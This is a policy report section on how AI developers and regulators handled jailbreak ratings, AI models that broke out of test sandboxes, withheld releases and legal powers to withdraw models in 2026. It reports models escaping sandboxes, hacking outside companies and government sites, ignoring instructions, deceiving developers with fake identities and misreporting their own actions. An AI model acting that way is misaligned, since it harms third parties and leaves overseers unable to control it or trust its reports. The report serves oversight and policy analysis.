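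In June, a clearinghouse could have given Anthropic and the government a score from someone who worked for neither. But officials could still have issued the order, and a collection of working jailbreaks for every leading model would attract thieves. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers and might get more work if companies adopted these proposals. Through that testing, Gleave has also seen closely how companies treat jailbreak reports. Gleave says they listen, but dispute the severity and set their own deadlines for a fix.

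### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Anthropic drafted CJS with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also involved OpenAI. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes it as an attempt to establish a common way to measure jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards.

The new framework closely resembles CJS. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that it has the same four components under slightly different names, each scored from 0 to 3. The first two give a severity rating and the other two a likelihood rating, and the sum gives a final grade from low to critical. Capability gain limits how high or low the final grade can be, so an easy and versatile jailbreak can't rate highly if it offers attackers nothing new. The Forum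 also compares jailbreaks with the tools available at the time, so its baseline changes too.

On the Forum's scale, a jailbreak gets 3 for scope if it works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding flaws and writing malware. It gets 3 for capability gain if the model can then carry out attacks about as well as it could without safeguards. Sacks described the effect of Amazon's bypass on Fable 5 in almost exactly those terms, while on Anthropic's account the bypass would score 0 for capability gain. The Forum stresses that developers must still deal with a jailbreak that scores 0, though their ordinary policies and security ratings should be enough to do so.

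The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises companies not to rely on the framework before then.

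## Withheld releases and legal powers of withdrawal, July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, developers mostly acted on safety concerns before releasing a model. OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests, but none is known to have suspended a released model as a result. On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to take a model off the EU market, but so far it has only sent requests for information.

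### Models that broke out of their tests

OpenAI disclosed the best-known incident in July. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was a service that fetched software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to their test.

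Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun offering to selected customers in June, and a more capable, unreleased model.

Anthropic then reported that Claude had got into the systems of three organisations during tests run by Irregular, an outside firm that had connected it to the real internet by mistake. Claude got in mainly through weak passwords and poorly protected services. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a similar mistake (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had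 hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular, as Willison noted.

Some incidents happened outside hacking tests. In June, an OpenAI model accessed an Australian health database without permission, and the company apologised in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two cases on US government websites. In one, OpenAI's agents found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education. In the other, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked to. Neither case appears to have exposed private information.

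### OpenAI pauses training

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to evidence that Astra, a model not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things without human help:

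- find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 7 August it could not rule this out. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that point, and called the pause OpenAI's first over safety.

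For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It also stopped any research job in which a frontier model could run code or reach the internet, and restarted these jobs one by one after checking them. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders make such decisions, but the company did not say who made this one.

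Further tests confirmed the concern about Astra. It built an attack that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold but that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

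Two days later OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra. Selected organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Only a small group of testers got its most advanced hacking abilities. The "Critical" rating delayed the public release by weeks and restricted some of the model's abilities.

#### The September pause

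OpenAI also introduced a rule for stopping a training run. If its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training that was supposed to have no access to the live internet found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses. It used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot, first about the capital of France and later about clues from its assigned task. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according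 to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

OpenAI then paused all training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said it would not resume training the model involved. It would restart the other work once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system again to look for other gaps. This was a clearer condition for restarting than the US government gave Anthropic in June.

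Anthropic, by contrast, insisted in August that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). It later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

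### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users (Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*). In tests, it sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or misreported its own actions. It was also less "lazy" than its predecessor, giving up less easily on hard tasks. The two results may be connected, since a model that keeps working for longer has more chances to go beyond its instructions.

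OpenAI withheld the model because it narrowly missed the company's standard for how a product should behave. That decision did not require finding that the model could cause a catastrophe. Jain described the standard as extremely high but gave no figure, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether a competitor's model would pass. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

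Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argued that OpenAI was right to cancel the model but should not have made the decision itself. A company loses customers when it holds a model back, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Competitors that are further behind have even more reason to release a risky model. Jackson wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. The argument about incentives is strong, but the June order shows that giving governments the decision is not enough without published criteria and a way for developers to appeal.

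Google announced on 30 September that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now and offer only restricted access. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) gives safety as the reason. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's internal governance bodies make such decisions.

### Why the released models stayed online

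The developers had a reasonable explanation for leaving their released models on sale. In the hacking tests, the models either ran without their normal safeguards or had internet access they were not supposed to have, so the test environments needed fixing. OpenAI tested the safeguards in customers' versions at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

But OpenAI ran that check itself, and another of its tests is less reassuring. It gave Sol very hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment to see whether the model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the exercises. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Customers were therefore using a model with a strong tendency to cheat in this way, and its safeguards kept them from seeing it.

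In June, officials had argued that a model should be judged by what it could do if its safeguards failed. By that standard, they had a stronger case for suspending Sol than for suspending Fable 5, since Sol had taken part in a real attack on a company. No US agency is known to have tried to suspend Sol, though Alabama opened an investigation, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and wanted to stay ahead.

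On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, attacked software projects without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, based on different tests. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 on the day the institute published its results, but kept GPT-6 Astra on sale.

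The difference is probably partly because a pause or a cancelled release mostly hurts OpenAI itself, whereas withdrawing GPT-6 Astra would also have hurt the company's customers.

OpenAI suspended its staff's use of an unreleased model that kept looking for ways round its restrictions. In one case, OpenAI told the model to report a result only on the company's internal chat system, but it posted the result publicly on GitHub. OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, rebuilt its monitoring to follow whole sequences of actions, and later restored restricted access for staff (IT Brief New Zealand). These steps closely follow the stages that O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023, and OpenAI controlled all of them. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company has since required models like Astra to pass alignment tests before staff can use them.

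### The EU's power to take a model off the market

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, which can do many kinds of task. Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models may pose a "systemic risk", roughly a danger serious enough to affect the whole EU market.

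Suppose the Commission came to doubt the safeguards of a model on sale in Europe. It could take these steps.

1. It asks the developer for documents and other information, such as test results, under Article 91. It has to give its reasons and set a deadline.
2. If the answers are not enough, or an official panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* page explains that it can demand access through the model's API or by other technical means, including source code.
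3. Its AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make those commitments binding and leave the matter there.
4. It can request a measure. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds: comply with the act's basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules or ignores a request. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

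Under the act, the fourth step is a request, but the threat of a fine makes it close to an order. Before asking a developer to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, Article 93 does not repeat that condition for withdrawing the model and requires only that withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect solid evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

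The act also uses "withdraw" more narrowly than this report does. For AI systems, "withdraw" means to stop a product from being offered, and "recall" means to get it back from its users or disable it. If the same meanings apply to models, the Commission would need a recall to cut off existing customers of a hosted model. Developers could do this by blocking access in particular countries, as OpenAI did in Italy.

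#### The developer's right to be heard

A recital in the act, reprinted by Springlex (2024), gives developers the procedural rights that EU law already gives to sellers of other products. The Commission must state its grounds and tell the developer how to appeal. It must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

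The developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months. Filing a case does not suspend the decision, though the court can order a temporary suspension. The court can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

Anthropic would have had much better protection under these rules in June. The Commission would have had to explain its concern, and the ten working days alone would have taken up most of the 18 days that Fable 5 was off. Officials who thought the danger was immediate could have used the urgent route, but they would still have had to give Anthropic a hearing soon afterwards. A customer such as Legion LegalTech would have gained less, because these rights belong to the developer and the act does not require anyone to warn customers.

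#### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer's test incidents, and could do so in December or wait until January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). In October it asked both companies how the breaches happened and whether they had affected European organisations. It received the replies on 24 November (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*) and was still assessing them on 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

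The companies' best defence is that the act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market. The Commission could answer that developers of the riskiest models must also assess and reduce risks from *developing* them. The exemption looks weaker for Sol, which OpenAI had already begun to offer to customers. It is also untested whether the Commission can fine a company for something that happened before its powers began in August.

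These proceedings would concern how the companies assessed risk, and the reports contain no sign that the Commission wants to take a model off the market. The Commission could still use the structured dialogue to obtain binding promises about future tests. That would probably do more good than withdrawing a model over a fault in a test environment.

### California and New York

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state does not have to publish the report.

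KQED reports that OpenAI did not have to notify California of the Hugging Face attack. California's reporting law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. One could argue that this exception does not apply because the test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape from OpenAI's own network. The state would still have to show that the model deceived OpenAI and made a catastrophe materially more likely.

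New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislature agreed to drop the ban.

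Neither California's law nor New York's lets the state withdraw a model. If a developer fails to report, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. In August, members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

| | US export-control letter, June 2026 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
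| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, with no evidence given | Breach of duties or serious concern about a systemic risk | Critical safety incident | Serious safety incident |
| Decision-maker | Commerce Secretary | European Commission | Developer; the state only receives a report | Developer; the state only receives a report |
| Notice | None; applied on receipt | Usually at least ten working days for the developer; none required for customers | Report to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report to the state within 72 hours |
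| Review | Very little in court | Hearing, then EU courts | Courts, if the state sues | Courts, if the state sues |
| Can it take a model offline? | Yes, in effect worldwide | Yes, in the EU | No | No |
| What it asks of a cloud platform hosting another company's model | Nothing directly; AWS acted at Anthropic's request | Nothing directly; the developer would have to get the platform to stop | Nothing | Nothing |

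The last row leaves a gap for models on Bedrock. If the Commission told Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the EU, Anthropic would again have to ask AWS to switch the model off. None of the four measures specifies how quickly a platform must respond or what it must tell its customers.

### Examiners inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

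METR has already examined much of the reasoning behind keeping Anthropic's models running. On 20 October it published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It found the company's evidence "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. Anthropic did not have to change anything in response.

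METR's staff could probably examine a suspension in the same way, since they work inside the company. At OpenAI, whether assessors could do so would depend on the scope agreed with each of them. Neither company has announced that assessors must approve a suspension or a model's return, or that customers can ask them to review a decision. The comparison with bank examiners therefore makes Anthropic's arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change. In a case like June's, the assessors would also see only the company's side of the evidence.

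They could still make it harder for a company to keep an incident quiet. In September Transluce reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, a detail OpenAI had not confirmed. Transluce was not yet one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. The new arrangement would give it better access but allow OpenAI to ask it to wait before publishing.

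### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November a group of non-profits, including Public Citizen, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported that the non-profits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

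The suit goes further than any regulator has, but it targets future models, so even a win might leave today's models on sale. The non-profits may first have to show that they are entitled to sue, because California's unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time it had to divert to respond to the unfair practice, which may help them. They would then have to persuade a judge to halt a whole industry's research under a law written for business misconduct, which seems unlikely. In early December the case was three weeks old, with no known ruling.
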